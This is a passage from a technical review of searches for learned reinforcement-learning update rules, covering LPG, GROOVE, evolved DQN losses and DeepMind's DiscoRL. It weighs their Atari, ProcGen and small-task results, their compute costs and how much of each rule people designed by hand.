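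The search found a prediction, made up of 30 numbers, that closely resembles a value function. In a grid world, some of the numbers became large near rewarding objects, and the high numbers then spread to neighbouring squares, as values do under TD learning. Oh and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the true values from the 30 numbers. At the discount factor in use, 0.995, this network did almost as well as one given ordinary TD predictions. The 30 numbers also captured the values at lower discount factors, down to 0.9, which a single value prediction could not. Predictions with different random starting points converged to almost the same numbers, although nothing in the method guaranteed this.

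They then gave agents a conventional value function, trained by a hand-designed TD method, and searched only for the policy part of the rule. This version did much worse than LPG on the meta-training environments and was not clearly better than A2C. To me, that comparison is the best evidence from this period that a search could improve on a human idea as well as rediscover it.

LPG also transferred surprisingly well to Atari. After meta-training on toy tasks alone, it trained agents that outperformed humans on 14 games, although it performed worse than A2C overall. Atari results improved quickly as the researchers added meta-training environments, and tasks with delayed rewards helped most.

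In *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023), Jackson, Jiang and colleagues studied this effect more carefully. They found that rules meta-learned on larger sets of random grid worlds did better on simplified Atari games, but that five hand-crafted grid worlds produced better rules than 64 random ones. Random grids seldom contain the mazes and other structures that make a task instructive.

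Their method, GROOVE, keeps LPG's form and adapts the meta-training environments to the rule. It trains one agent on a grid world with the learned rule and another with A2C, and computes

regret = (final return with A2C) − (final return with the learned rule).

GROOVE reuses the grid worlds with the highest regret, which are those where A2C most outperforms the learned rule. A better learning rule therefore exists for these tasks. Measuring regret against a perfect policy instead worked less well. Jackson and colleagues suspect that this selects artificially difficult tasks, because it ignores how long an agent needs to learn.

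GROOVE scored higher than LPG on 39 Atari games and lower on 17, and the two tied on Montezuma's Revenge. Both rules have the same form and were learned with the same kind of meta-gradient, so the improvement must have come from the choice of tasks. Both still performed worse than the best hand-designed rules.

Jackson and colleagues connect GROOVE to two of Clune's pillars, learning algorithms and environments. Its progress on environments is fairly limited, because people defined the space of possible grid worlds and a hand-designed criterion selects the useful ones. That criterion would also become less useful if the learned rule overtook A2C, since comparison with A2C would no longer show where a better rule is possible.

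### Evolving losses as short programs

A neural update rule is hard to read. Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched instead for losses that people could write down as formulas. Their point of reference was DQN, which learns predictions Q(s, a) and usually takes the action with the highest one. Its loss is δ², where

δ = Q(s, a) − Y and Y = r + γ max_a′ Q_targ(s′, a′).

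Y is a TD target that assumes the agent will next take the action with the highest estimated value. Q_targ is an older copy of the network, used to keep the target steady.

Co-Reyes and colleagues represented each loss as a graph. The inputs are the state, action, reward, next state and discount factor. Each node applies an operation, such as adding two numbers, taking a maximum or running a neural network, and the last node outputs the loss. DQN takes seven of these nodes, and the search allowed up to 20. The search worked as follows:

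1. Fill a population with 300 graphs, either random ones or ones built around DQN.
2. Draw 25 graphs at random and choose the one with the best score as the parent.
3. Copy the parent and replace one node with a random operation on random inputs.
4. Check that the new graph outputs a single number that depends on the agent's parameters. Then run it on ten random inputs, and if its outputs match those of an earlier graph, reuse the earlier score.
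5. Otherwise, train an agent with it on CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, and stop there if the agent does badly.
6. Train agents on the harder tasks and add up their scores, which reward fast learning as well as good final performance.
7. Add the new graph to the population and remove the oldest one.

Removing the oldest graph rather than the worst prevents a mediocre loss with one lucky score from staying in the population indefinitely, which could otherwise happen because RL scores are noisy. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that losses are likely to remain only if they do well again when retrained.

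The early checks saved a lot of computation. By the end of a run, about 70 percent of new graphs duplicated earlier ones, and the CartPole check eliminated about 40 percent of the rest, so only about 180 in every 1,000 needed evaluation on the full set of tasks. A run evaluated around 20,000 programs in three days on 300 processors.

Starting from random graphs, the search found exactly the DQN loss when the tasks were CartPole and a lunar lander. With CartPole alone, it found the same formula without the discount factor.

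Starting from DQN led to something new. The first of the two rules that Co-Reyes and colleagues highlighted is DQNClipped:

L = max[Q(s, a), δ² + Y] + max[Q(s, a) − Y, γ (max_a′ Q_targ(s′, a′))²].

The first maximum equals Q(s, a) when δ is greater than δ², that is, when the prediction is above its target by less than 1. Gradient descent then pushes the prediction down with constant strength, whereas under DQN the push weakens as the error shrinks. The second maximum usually has no effect because it equals its right-hand part, which doesn't depend on the parameters being trained. In the runs analysed, the rule behaved like ordinary DQN about 95 percent of the time, and it applied the extra downward push more often early in training.

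The other rule, DQNReg, is much simpler:

L = δ² + 0.1 Q(s, a).

The first term is DQN's own loss, and the second penalizes high predictions. The penalty can help because DQN tends to overestimate. Suppose two actions are each worth 10 and the agent predicts 9 and 11. The errors average zero, but the maximum in Y is 11, and bootstrapping passes that error back to earlier states. Researchers had known about this problem for years, and double DQN, a hand-designed rule from 2015, addresses it. Conservative Q-learning, published in 2020, also adds a term that restrains the predictions, though in a different way. The search's contribution was the penalty's very simple form.

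DQNReg is even closer to familiar ideas than it looks. Training treats Y as a constant, so we can complete the square:

δ² + 0.1 Q(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − (Y − 0.05))² + terms that do not contain Q(s, a).

DQNReg is therefore exactly DQN with 0.05 subtracted from the reward at every step. Researchers often add a small penalty per step by hand to make agents finish sooner. Such a penalty also lowers the predictions for actions the agent has tried, which makes untried ones look better. This may partly explain why DQNReg solved some grid worlds in which DQN and double DQN collected no reward at all.

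The penalty also explains why DQNReg's predictions stayed well below the true returns and never converged to them. With γ = 0.99 and 20 steps to go, the penalties add up to 0.91, nearly as much as the reward of 1 for completing most of the grid-world tasks. In an environment with rewards a hundred times smaller, the same penalty would be far larger than the rewards. Co-Reyes and colleagues suggest that the penalty's weight may need tuning for each environment.

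On the meta-training environments, DQNReg scored 3.907 in total, against 2.28 for plain DQN. It matched or beat DQN and double DQN on almost all the other control and grid-world tasks. It also beat DQN, double DQN and PPO on the four Atari games reported, with 65,516 points on Road Runner against 44,127 for the next-best method, even though the search had never used images. But four games are a small sample, and the scores for the other methods came from earlier papers. The comparison also left out Rainbow, a much stronger hand-designed successor to DQN from 2018.

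### What rediscovery shows

The searches repeatedly produced ideas that were already known, namely TD learning, value functions, and penalties on overestimated values. Even the loss evolved in 2018 had gradients that correlated at about 0.5 with PPO's, although a hand-designed loss had helped that search at the start.

These rediscoveries can be read as evidence that the searches work. Co-Reyes and colleagues allowed 26 operations, which gives about 8 billion possible seven-operation sequences, before counting the choice of inputs. Many of these are invalid or equivalent, but a run that evaluates 20,000 programs would still be very unlikely to find DQN by chance. Rediscovery also tests a search on a problem with a known answer. Two quite different searches found bootstrapping, so it is probably a good solution to a real problem and not just a convention among researchers.

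A less flattering reading is that the searches added little to what people knew and started from human ingredients. Co-Reyes and colleagues gave the agent a Q network, an older copy of that network, a store of past experience and a way of choosing actions. The operations available to the search included taking the maximum of a list and multiplying by 0.1, which is the source of the 0.1 in DQNReg. LPG had a freer form, but its inputs at every step included the reward, the discount factor, and the agent's predictions for the current and next states, which are the quantities in the TD formula. People who knew TD learning had chosen these inputs, and the search had to find a way to use them.

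I think both readings are right, but about different claims. Rediscovery is modest evidence for parity, because a search that could not recover good known rules would have little chance of matching the best ones. It is almost no evidence for replacement, because the search took three days on 300 processors to find a formula that was already available.

The searches may also have found more new ideas than the reports suggest, because people recognize known ideas most easily. Co-Reyes and colleagues repeated the search behind DQNReg ten times. Two of the four runs that reached the top score found DQNReg, and the other two found formulas that were harder to interpret. Oh and colleagues tested whether LPG's predictions contained information about the true values, so a value function was the main thing their test could detect. Researchers can sometimes derive a new formula from a learned rule,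 as they did with Discovered Policy Optimisation in 2022, but this takes additional work.

### Limits of the early work

The early experiments used small agents and simple tasks, partly to save computation. The policies in the 2018 experiments had two layers of 64 units, and many of LPG's agents were tables with an entry for each state. Jackson and colleagues used grid worlds because they were fast to simulate, but acknowledged that their conclusions might not hold in more complex environments.

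Each rule covered only part of the learning algorithm, and some covered more than others. The LPG and GROOVE rules updated both the agent's predictions and its policy. Co-Reyes and colleagues searched only among loss functions close to DQN's, for agents with a fixed list of actions, and did not change how those agents choose actions.

Comparisons with hand-designed rules often favored the learned rules. Houthooft and colleagues tuned PPO only moderately and noted that methods like it struggle with the small batches of experience used in their experiments. Their results are therefore weak evidence that learned rules could match the best hand-designed rules of 2018. Later learned rules failed to match the best hand-designed ones on Atari, but this isn't strong evidence that learned rules can't do so, because nobody had yet run a search with large agents on difficult tasks.

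## DiscoRL: a learned rule tested against the best hand-designed ones

Oh and colleagues at DeepMind found DiscoRL through such a search. They kept the central idea of their 2020 rule, in which a neural network supplies targets for predictions that have no assigned meaning, but moved the search from toy grid worlds to full video games and used much larger agents. They also gave the agent a hand-written value function, which they had deliberately left out in 2020. A search on 57 Atari games produced the rule Disco57, and a search on 103 environments produced Disco103.

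### What the agent outputs

At every step, an agent that learns with DiscoRL produces five outputs:

- π(s), its policy, which gives a probability for each action.
- y(s), a vector of 600 numbers that depends on the observation.
- z(s, a), another vector of 600 numbers for each action the agent could take.
- q(s, a), the action value, which predicts the return after each action.
- p(s, a), the auxiliary policy prediction, which predicts what the agent's policy will be one step later if it takes action a.

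The sizes come from *disco-torch*, a PyTorch version of Disco103 on PyPI. In a game with 18 actions, the five outputs total 22,560 numbers per step, and y and z make up about half of them.

The researchers fixed the meanings of q and p in advance, but y and z have no meaning at the start of the search. y could hold a prediction of the return from the current state, and z could hold a prediction of the return after a particular action. Since q already covers the latter, the search can use z for something else. It appears to have done so, because the final predictions contain information about upcoming events, such as large rewards, that the value function lacks.

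### How the meta-network sets targets

The discovered rule is a neural network called the meta-network. It reads a short stretch of the agent's experience (about 29 steps in the PyTorch version) and outputs a target for the policy and for each of the two unlabelled vectors. Its inputs are the agent's outputs, the rewards and a signal that marks the end of an episode. Like the 2020 rule, it doesn't receive the game's observations. It processes every action with the same weights, so one rule can train agents with 3 or 18 actions.

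The meta-network reads the stretch from the last step to the first. Hand-written rules often do this too, because it is an easy way to pass information about later events to earlier steps. To calculate returns, for example, a rule only has to carry one number from each step to the one before. Suppose an agent receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1 and then predicts a return of 5 from the state it has reached. With γ = 0.9, the return at the third step is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. At the second step it is 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.95, and at the first it is 0.9 × 4.95, or about 4.46.

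DiscoRL replaces that number with the memory of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. In Disco103, this memory holds 256 numbers. The search determines what they represent and how each step changes them, so it could arrive at the calculation above or at many others. As in 2020, the stretches are short, so a good rule needs some form of bootstrapping to account for later rewards.

A second recurrent network, which works more slowly, receives averages over whole batches of experience, keeps its memory from one update to the next, and adjusts how the first network behaves. The rule can therefore treat an experienced agent differently from a new one, much as researchers often lower the learning rate by hand late in training. Oh and colleagues' 2020 rule had no such component. According to PyPI, Disco103 has 754,000 parameters in total, far fewer than most of the agents it might train.

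### How the agent learns from the targets

The agent changes its parameters θ to reduce this loss:

L(θ) = E[ D(π̂, π_θ(s)) + D(ŷ, y_θ(s)) + D(ẑ, z_θ(s, a)) + L_aux ],

L_aux = D(q̂, q_θ(s, a)) + D(p̂, p_θ(s, a)).

The hats mark targets. The meta-network supplies π̂, ŷ and ẑ, while formulas that people wrote supply q̂ and p̂. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

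D(P, Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x)).

The divergence D is zero when the agent's policy and the meta-network's target are identical. If the agent gives two actions probabilities of 0.5 each and the target is 0.8 and 0.2, D is about 0.19. A network usually produces probabilities from unbounded scores, and the derivative of D with respect to an action's score is the current probability minus the target, here −0.3 for the first action and +0.3 for the second. A gradient step of size 1 applied directly to the scores would raise the first action's probability from 0.5 to about 0.65. The meta-network therefore determines the direction and strength of the pull on the policy, but the size of the move also depends on the agent's learning rate, which people choose.

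The target q̂ comes from Retrace, a hand-designed method from 2016. Like TD learning, Retrace combines rewards with later predictions, but it also corrects for old experience. DiscoRL agents learn partly from stored episodes, in which they may have taken actions they are now less likely to take. Retrace gives less weight to what followed such an action. If the agent took an action with probability 0.6 and would now take it with probability 0.3, the correction halves the weight of what came after. The target p̂ is the agent's policy in the next state.

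Most earlier searches looked for a loss that outputs a single number. DiscoRL's meta-network outputs targets instead, and Oh and colleagues argue that this makes the space of possible rules strictly larger. TD learning, for example, changes the prediction V for the current state by an amount proportional to r + γV′ − V and leaves the next state's prediction V′ unchanged. No ordinary loss L(V, V′) has this update as its gradient, because leaving V′ unchanged would require L not to depend on V′, but the change to V does depend on V′. DQN avoids the problem because its designers chose to treat the target as a constant. When the meta-network outputs targets, the search doesn't need this step to be specified by hand.

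### Running the outer loop at scale

The search starts from a meta-network with random weights, so the first agents learn almost nothing useful. Many agents train in parallel, each in its own environment, all using the same meta-network. The search for Disco57 used 128 agents, a little over two per game, and the search for Disco103 used 206, two per environment. The outer loop updates the meta-network using a meta-gradient computed through each agent's last 20 updates.

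Twenty updates are a tiny part of an agent's training. According to *GREMLIN*, agents in DiscoRL's search trained for 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps before new ones replaced them. *GREMLIN*'s own smaller version uses 280 new steps per update. At that rate, even an agent trained for only 20 million steps would make about 71,000 updates. The outer loop uses agents at all stages of training, so it can learn what helps early and late in training, but it is still biased against changes whose benefits are slow to appear.

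A longer window would take a lot of memory, because the standard method's memory use grows in proportion to the number of updates (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*). The meta-gradient also contains gradients of gradients, which take a lot of computation.

Kemaev and colleagues found a cheaper way to do the same calculation. Part of it multiplies a vector v by H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. H is symmetric, so

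vH = (Hvᵀ)ᵀ.

Both sides have the same value, but software can compute the right-hand side without storing the gradient calculation's intermediate results, because it carries the vector forward through that calculation. In a representative case, this reduced active memory by up to 95 percent and running time by 25 percent, and it required changing only a few lines of code. All the public meta-gradient code the researchers checked used the less efficient order. DiscoRL's search used this method along with other engineering improvements, such as recomputing some intermediate results when needed.

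### Results on Atari

Oh and colleagues froze Disco57 and tested it by using it to train new agents. On Atari, these agents reached an interquartile mean (IQM) of 13.86, higher than the IQM of any published hand-designed rule. Researchers usually scale Atari scores so that random play is 0 and a human player is 1. The IQM averages the middle half of the scores, which keeps a few extreme scores from dominating the result. Averaged over that middle half, Disco57's agents improved on random play by nearly 14 times as much as a human does.

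The rules that Disco57 beat include the previous record holder, MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm that learns a model of its environment and uses it to search through possible moves. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) points out that Disco57 also needs less running time. An agent trained with Disco57 chooses its moves without searching.

The IQM leaves out an agent's worst quarter of games, which are often the ones that need the most exploration. Agents can also be compared by the number of games on which they beat a human. A hand-designed agent called Agent57 had already reached the maximum of 57 in 2020, using about 90 billion frames of play per game, far more than a usual Atari experiment.

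The search had used these same 57 games, so the Atari result is closer to a training score than to a test of generality. The comparison with hand-designed rules is fairer than this suggests, because researchers have also tuned DQN and its successors on these games for over a decade, and an idea that failed on Atari had little chance of publication. The result shows that an automated search can fit a rule to Atari better than people have, which no earlier search had managed.

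### Results on games outside the search

Held-out benchmarks, which played no part in a search, are a better test of whether a rule is general. These are the results for both rules:

| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari (57 games) | Used in the search; IQM of 13.86 | Used in the search; similar to Disco57 |
| ProcGen (16 games with randomly generated levels) | Held out; above published methods | Used in the search; above Disco57 |
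| DMLab-30 (30 tasks in 3D worlds) | Held out | Used in the search; above Disco57 |
| Crafter (a survival game) | Held out; competitive | Held out; human level |
| NetHack (a long dungeon game) | Held out; third on the 2021 challenge leaderboard | Held out; above Disco57 |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | Held out | Held out; close to MuZero |

Disco57's strongest result is on the ProcGen benchmark. ProcGen games look different from Atari games and keep generating new levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves. Disco57 was developed without these games, yet agents trained with it outscored those trained with the published methods, including MuZero.

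The NetHack result is impressive because a game can last many thousands of moves and a single mistake can end it. Disco57's agents placed third on the leaderboard of a 2021 NeurIPS challenge without extra rewards designed for NetHack or handwritten subtasks. The leaderboard was four years old when Disco57 appeared, so the ranking doesn't compare it with the best methods of 2025.

On Sokoban, Disco103 came close to MuZero's performance. Looking ahead helps in this game because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out again, and MuZero plans ahead explicitly. DiscoRL can change only how an agent learns, so it can't give the agent a planning procedure. This may limit how well any rule of this form can do on such puzzles.

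The researchers ran a small search over learning rates on the held-out benchmarks, so the rule isn't quite ready to use on a new task without tuning. Hand-designed rules are normally tuned this way too, and trying a few learning rates is unlikely to explain a large difference in scores. The hand-designed methods' scores came from published work by other researchers, who made their own choices about tuning and network size, so small differences in the table deserve little weight.

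Oh and colleagues also found that the rules work for agents with many more parameters and much more training data than the agents used in the search. This weakens Byrnes's objection about the resources that long trials need. But so far the evidence covers only game-playing agents, and even the largest are much smaller than a language model.

### More environments and harder ones

Several results suggest that the quality of a learned rule depends heavily on the environments used in the search. Searches with more Atari games produced rules that did better on ProcGen, which none of those searches had used. Replacing the Atari games with grid worlds like those in the 2020 work produced a much weaker rule. Disco103, whose search added ProcGen and DMLab-30 to Atari, beat Disco57 on every benchmark in the main comparison except Atari itself.

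The grid-world result helps explain the earlier disappointments. The search for the 2020 rule used roughly 10 billion steps. Disco57 reached its best form after about 34 billion, only 3.4 times as many, so a shortage of experience is unlikely to be the main reason the earlier rule was weak. A grid world presents few of the problems that make RL difficult, such as learning to recognize objects from pixels while the policy is still changing, and the search can't favor rules for handling problems that their agents never meet.

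The comparison between Disco57 and Disco103 is harder to interpret because Disco103's search used not only 81 percent more environments but also 88 percent more computation and 61 percent more agents. Its better scores on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban could come from the greater variety of tasks, the additional computation or both. Its improvement on ProcGen is even weaker evidence because ProcGen had been added to the search.

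If variety is what matters, better rules will need a steady supply of new environments, which people currently make. The benchmarks used in the search for Disco103 took several research groups years to build. Clune's third pillar, generating environments automatically, may therefore limit progress on his second, learning the learning algorithms.

### What happens without a value function

Oh and colleagues also removed parts of the system to find out how much each contributed. Without the hand-written value function, the discovered rule performed far worse.

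That is a change from 2020, when their rule did better than a version that relied on a value function and had no unlabelled predictions. DiscoRL has both a value function and unlabelled predictions, y and z. It needs the value function even though y and z are large enough to encode a replacement.

The likely reason is that a search has great difficulty getting started without a value function. At first, the predictions y and z are noise. Better targets for them don't help the agent until the rule has also learned to use the predictions in its policy targets, and it can't learn that while they are noise. In 2020, Oh and colleagues described this kind of search as very hard and unstable, and they tried to steady it by adding terms to the meta-objective that penalized overconfident policies and predictions, as well as very large targets. A value function avoids much of the difficulty because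 q contains useful information about rewards early in training, whatever the meta-network does.

The experiment leaves open whether a longer search, or one that phased out the value function gradually, could find a replacement for it. But results so far fairly consistently favor keeping it. MetaGenRL's agents made no meaningful progress without value estimates, and the 2020 rule, which didn't use them, lost to an ordinary actor-critic method on Atari. The only discovered rules that have beaten the best hand-designed ones were built around a value function, a long-standing idea in reinforcement learning.

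The rule also uses the unlabelled predictions for bootstrapping. When the researchers altered the agent's later predictions, the current targets changed considerably. Disco57's advantage over older rules therefore probably comes from combining a familiar value function with predictions that nobody designed.

### Was the search cheaper than human research?

The search for Disco57 ran for 64 hours on 1,024 cores of Google's TPUv3 AI chips, or about 65,500 core-hours. The search for Disco103 ran for 60 hours on 2,048 cores, or about 122,900 core-hours. Both searches used between 1,100 and 1,200 core-hours per environment.

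Discovering Disco57 took 600 million steps per game, equivalent to running about three standard 200-million-step Atari experiments on every game. Oh and colleagues conclude that this is arguably more efficient than discovering a rule by hand, which usually takes many more experiments as well as the researchers' time.

Counting steps understates how much computation the search used, because a meta-training step takes more computation than an ordinary training step. Agent57 used 90 billion frames, 150 times the 600 million steps in Disco57's search (or nearly 40 times, if each step covers four frames). Yet Disco57's search used about 1,150 core-hours, while *Atari-5* (2022) estimates that Agent57 needed only 375 GPU hours per game, along with many ordinary processors.

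Computing time is a better basis for comparison. Rainbow, the hand-designed successor to DQN, combines several earlier improvements, and its designers tested it on all 57 games. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) estimates that five runs of each game, at five days a run, took about 34,200 GPU hours, not including tuning. *Atari-5* assumes ten days a run, which would double the figure. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) gives the total computing time, including tuning, for a more recent hand-designed method that encourages agents to explore, but it calls this total a loose upper bound.

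| Work | What the figure covers | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | One search | 65,500 TPUv3 core-hours |
| Disco103 | One search | 122,900 TPUv3 core-hours |
| Rainbow | Final experiments, without tuning | 34,200 GPU hours |
| Optimistic exploration | Final experiments and tuning | 57,900 GPU hours and 5.8 million CPU hours |

The chips differ, so the comparison is rough. A TPUv3 core has about half the peak speed of a V100, the GPU used in the exploration work, so the search for Disco57 would have taken around 33,000 V100 hours and the search for Disco103 around 61,000. Either search used about as much compute as the experiments behind a single large paper on a hand-designed method. Human researchers needed many such papers to get from DQN to MuZero, so the claim that the search used less compute is plausible if it refers only to the final search.

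The case is much weaker for the project as a whole. The figures for DiscoRL leave out failed searches, the tuning of the outer loop, and the experiments that tested the finished rules. Nine researchers wrote the paper, and five years passed between their 2020 rule and this one. The search also started with a value function, Retrace and the KL divergence, which people had worked to discover long before. A fair account of human research would have to include its failures too, and nobody has added up the resources used on either side.

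The resources needed for the next search matter more for the replacement claim. Now that the system exists, a team with enough chips can look for a new rule in less than three days. If developers needed a rule for a new kind of task, this search might take far fewer resources than years of research, provided the system's design suited the task and someone had built suitable environments.

### What people still designed

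The search determined the 754,000 parameters of the meta-network, and through them the targets for the policy and the meaning of y and z.

People supplied the rest:

- **Predictions with fixed meanings.** These are the value function, with its Retrace target, and the auxiliary policy prediction.
- **The form of the update.** The agent always moves towards targets, and the distance to each one is a KL divergence.
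- **The meta-network's design.** People chose to have it read backwards, gave it a second, slower network, and decided which information it receives.
- **The agent.** Its neural network, its store of past experience and its optimizer are all hand-designed. So is a trick that steadies learning, in which a slow-moving copy of the agent mixes 90 percent of its old parameters with 10 percent of the current ones at each update.
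- **The environments.** People wrote the games and the rewards, and chose which games to use.
- **The outer loop.** This includes the meta-objective, the 20-update window, the agents' lifetimes, the method for estimating the meta-gradient and the optimizer that applies it.

*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* makes a similar list and treats it as one of the work's main limitations. A rule can still match the best human designs if it contains some of their parts, since parity concerns the quality of the finished rule. Rainbow was also largely a combination of existing ideas. The list matters more for Clune's larger thesis, because an AI-GA would have to find many of these parts itself.

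The list also shows that, as this line of work has progressed, the boundary between what people supply and what the search finds has moved in both directions. Evolved Policy Gradients and MetaGenRL searched for a loss for the policy. DiscoRL's search determined what two large sets of predictions should mean and how the agent should use them. But DiscoRL also brought back a human idea that the 2020 rule had left out, and performance improved greatly.

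### How far the result supports parity

The ProcGen evaluation of Disco57 is close to a clean test of whether a learned rule can match hand-designed ones, because the rule was frozen, the tasks were new and the hand-designed rivals were strong. The remaining doubts are about whether the researchers and their competitors tuned their methods equally well, and these seem too small to overturn the result. DiscoRL is good evidence that, for video games with a fixed list of actions, a search can find rules that match the best hand-designed ones and beat them on some benchmarks.

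Outsiders can't easily repeat that test. Oh and colleagues released their code and the weights of Disco103, but Disco103 trained on ProcGen, so running it on ProcGen can't show whether a rule discovered on Atari works there. Other researchers have to test Disco103 on new tasks. In an early trial in *GREMLIN*, with small agents and short training, it outperformed DQN on only two of six tasks.

The larger limitation is that all the evidence comes from games. A game gives an exact reward, restarts on demand and runs much faster than real time, so an agent can practise for hundreds of millions of steps. By contrast, robots wear out, and customer satisfaction is hard to score. Video games have also been the main testing ground for RL since the mid-2010s, so hand-designed rules are strongest there, but researchers also know best how to set up an agent for them. We can't tell from success in games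 whether a search would do as well in an area with less knowledge to build on.

DiscoRL's design also relies on a short list of actions. The agent outputs a separate z vector for each action and an auxiliary prediction, p, with one number for every pair of actions. With 18 actions, z has 10,800 numbers and p has 324. A robot arm that can move by any amount has no such list. A language model does, because it chooses each word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 entries, z would need 60 million numbers at every step and p would need 10 billion. Researchers would have to redesign what the agent predicts before they could try a rule like DiscoRL on such a model.

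## Tests of learned rules by other researchers and in new settings

Since DeepMind released Disco103, a few outside researchers have trained agents with it, mostly on problems much smaller than DeepMind's benchmarks. Others have used far less computing power to search for new rules, or have compared search methods. Learned rules often work in settings quite unlike those used in the search, but they seldom clearly beat the best hand-designed rules there.

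### A rule learned from random games

*GREMLIN*, by the independent researcher Octave Gaspard, combines two of Clune's pillars, learned learning algorithms and generated environments, in a small test. Gaspard replaced the human-made games used in DiscoRL's search with games whose dynamics and rewards come from neural networks with random weights. A computer can produce an unlimited number of these games.

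Each game has a state of 32 numbers, four actions and 128 steps. One random network works out the next state from the current state and the action. Two more determine the reward:

r = −½ · [the action differs from the recommended one] + ½ · f(next state).

The bracket equals 1 if the agent does not take the action the second network recommends, and 0 otherwise. The third network, f, gives each state a score between −1 and 1. The first term gives the agent something to learn at every step. The second term can make it worthwhile to ignore the recommendation if doing so leads to better states.

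Many random games would be pointless to learn, so Gaspard screened them. A game passed only if agents trained with Double DQN outscored both the best single action and the best repeating sequence of actions. The search used 16 of the first 48 games to pass. It started from random weights and ran for 224.8 million steps, or about 14 million per game, compared with 600 million per game in Disco57's search. Gaspard ran the search only once, and it took about 616 GPU-hours.

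On all 16 games, the finished rule trained better agents than its random starting weights did, but worse agents than DQN did. On four generated games left out of the search, the rule closed an average of 96 percent of the gap between random play and DQN, so it had not simply memorized the 16 games.

Gaspard then tried the rule on six tasks that people had designed. These are the average final scores of five agents, where higher is better:

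| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| Lunar lander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

On all six tasks, the new rule beat its untrained version but trailed DQN. Its results varied a lot between agents. On Space Invaders, three of the five agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN's average, while the other two scored 19 and 34, far worse than agents trained with the random weights.

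The experiment shows that a search run on random games can find something useful about learning in general. It doesn't show that random games are a good substitute for games made by people, or even for simple grid worlds, because Gaspard did not run the same search on other tasks with the same budget. The rule might have fallen short of DQN because the games were too alike, the search was too short, or both.

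People also made many of the decisions about the environments. Gaspard chose the family of games and the form of the reward, and used a hand-designed rule, Double DQN, to filter the games, much as GROOVE used A2C. This filter excludes any game that Double DQN can't learn in 65,536 interactions, although the search might need such games to find a rule better than Double DQN.

### Disco103 on small tasks

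Disco103 trailed DQN on four of the six tasks in the table and led on Seaquest and Qbert. Its lead on Seaquest is small compared with the differences between individual agents, so only its lead on Qbert is fairly clear.

This is weak evidence of how well Disco103 can perform at its best. *GREMLIN*'s agents had small networks, and on Atari they read the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen. They trained for 4 million decisions per game, while DeepMind's Atari agents trained for 200 million steps. Disco103's average on Qbert rose from 327 to 874 between the early measurement and the final one, so longer training might well have raised it further. The learned rules used the same learning rate on every task, whereas DeepMind had tried several on its held-out benchmarks. In the final evaluation, DQN's agents always took the action they rated highest, while Disco103's agents sampled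 actions from their policies, which may have lowered their scores.

Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, used small tasks to study one difficulty at a time. In the simplest, Catch, the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. According to PyPI, agents trained with the PyTorch port of Disco103 learn to catch every ball, as they do with DeepMind's original code.

Luo multiplied the rewards in Catch by factors ranging from 0.001 to 1,000. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can disrupt a learning rule such as DQNReg, whose penalty is fixed. Across the whole range, agents trained with Disco103 covered at least 80 percent of the distance from random to perfect play. A2C failed at a factor of 1,000 until Luo added a hand-designed method that rescales the rewards.

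Disco103 seems to be robust partly because the memory of its slower network helps it adjust to the scale of the rewards, a task people usually handle with a separate technique. When Luo reset this memory to zero after every update, the rule still coped with larger rewards but no longer with much smaller ones. In a simplified version of Breakout, though, resetting the memory did not reduce the range of reward scales the rule could handle.

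Disco103 had mixed results against hand-designed rules. In a version of Catch that never restarts, its agents scored 0.94 on a scale where random play is 0 and perfect play is 1, and DQN's scored 0.77. In another endless task, tracking a target, DQN's agents scored 0.96 and Disco103's scored 0.73. Luo also used DeepSea, a test of exploration in which the agent finds a reward only after a long series of correct moves. Disco103, DQN and A2C all solved it in most runs up to a depth of 12, and none did so at greater depths. The search over 103 environments therefore did not produce a rule that explores noticeably better than these two older ones.

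One of Luo's comparisons shows how easily a test can credit a rule with an advantage that comes from elsewhere. Halfway through training on Catch, Luo reversed the controls. Disco103's agents recovered much faster than DQN's, as if the learned rule were better at adapting. But DQN's agents were learning from a store of up to 100,000 past steps, many of them recorded under the old controls. Luo repeated the test with a store the same size as Disco103's and again with one emptied at the moment of the switch:

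| DQN's store of past experience | Disco103's lead over DQN after the switch |
|---|---|
| 100,000 steps | +0.516 |
| 28,672 steps, matching Disco103's | −0.090 |
| 100,000 steps, emptied at the switch | −0.315 |

The figures compare the areas under the two learning curves after the switch. Disco103 appeared to do better because the agents kept different amounts of old experience, and a fairer comparison put DQN ahead. Many comparisons between learned and hand-designed rules test whole systems that also differ in their stores of past experience, networks and settings, so other results could have the same flaw.

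Luo also tried the full Atari version of Pong. All 30 runs stayed near the lowest possible score, and after a million interactions the first layer of the network no longer responded to a set of test images. Pong was one of the games used in the search that produced Disco103, so the set-up is a more likely cause of the failure than the rule. The failure still suggests that reproducing DeepMind's results may take some expertise, even with the weights available.

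### Learning with a teammate

DeepMind's search trained agents that acted alone. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, by Luo and Ersha Li, tests Disco103 on teams of agents, mainly comparing it with MAPPO, a hand-designed version of PPO for multiple agents. In three simple tasks, MAPPO had a higher average score over training in all 24 comparisons.

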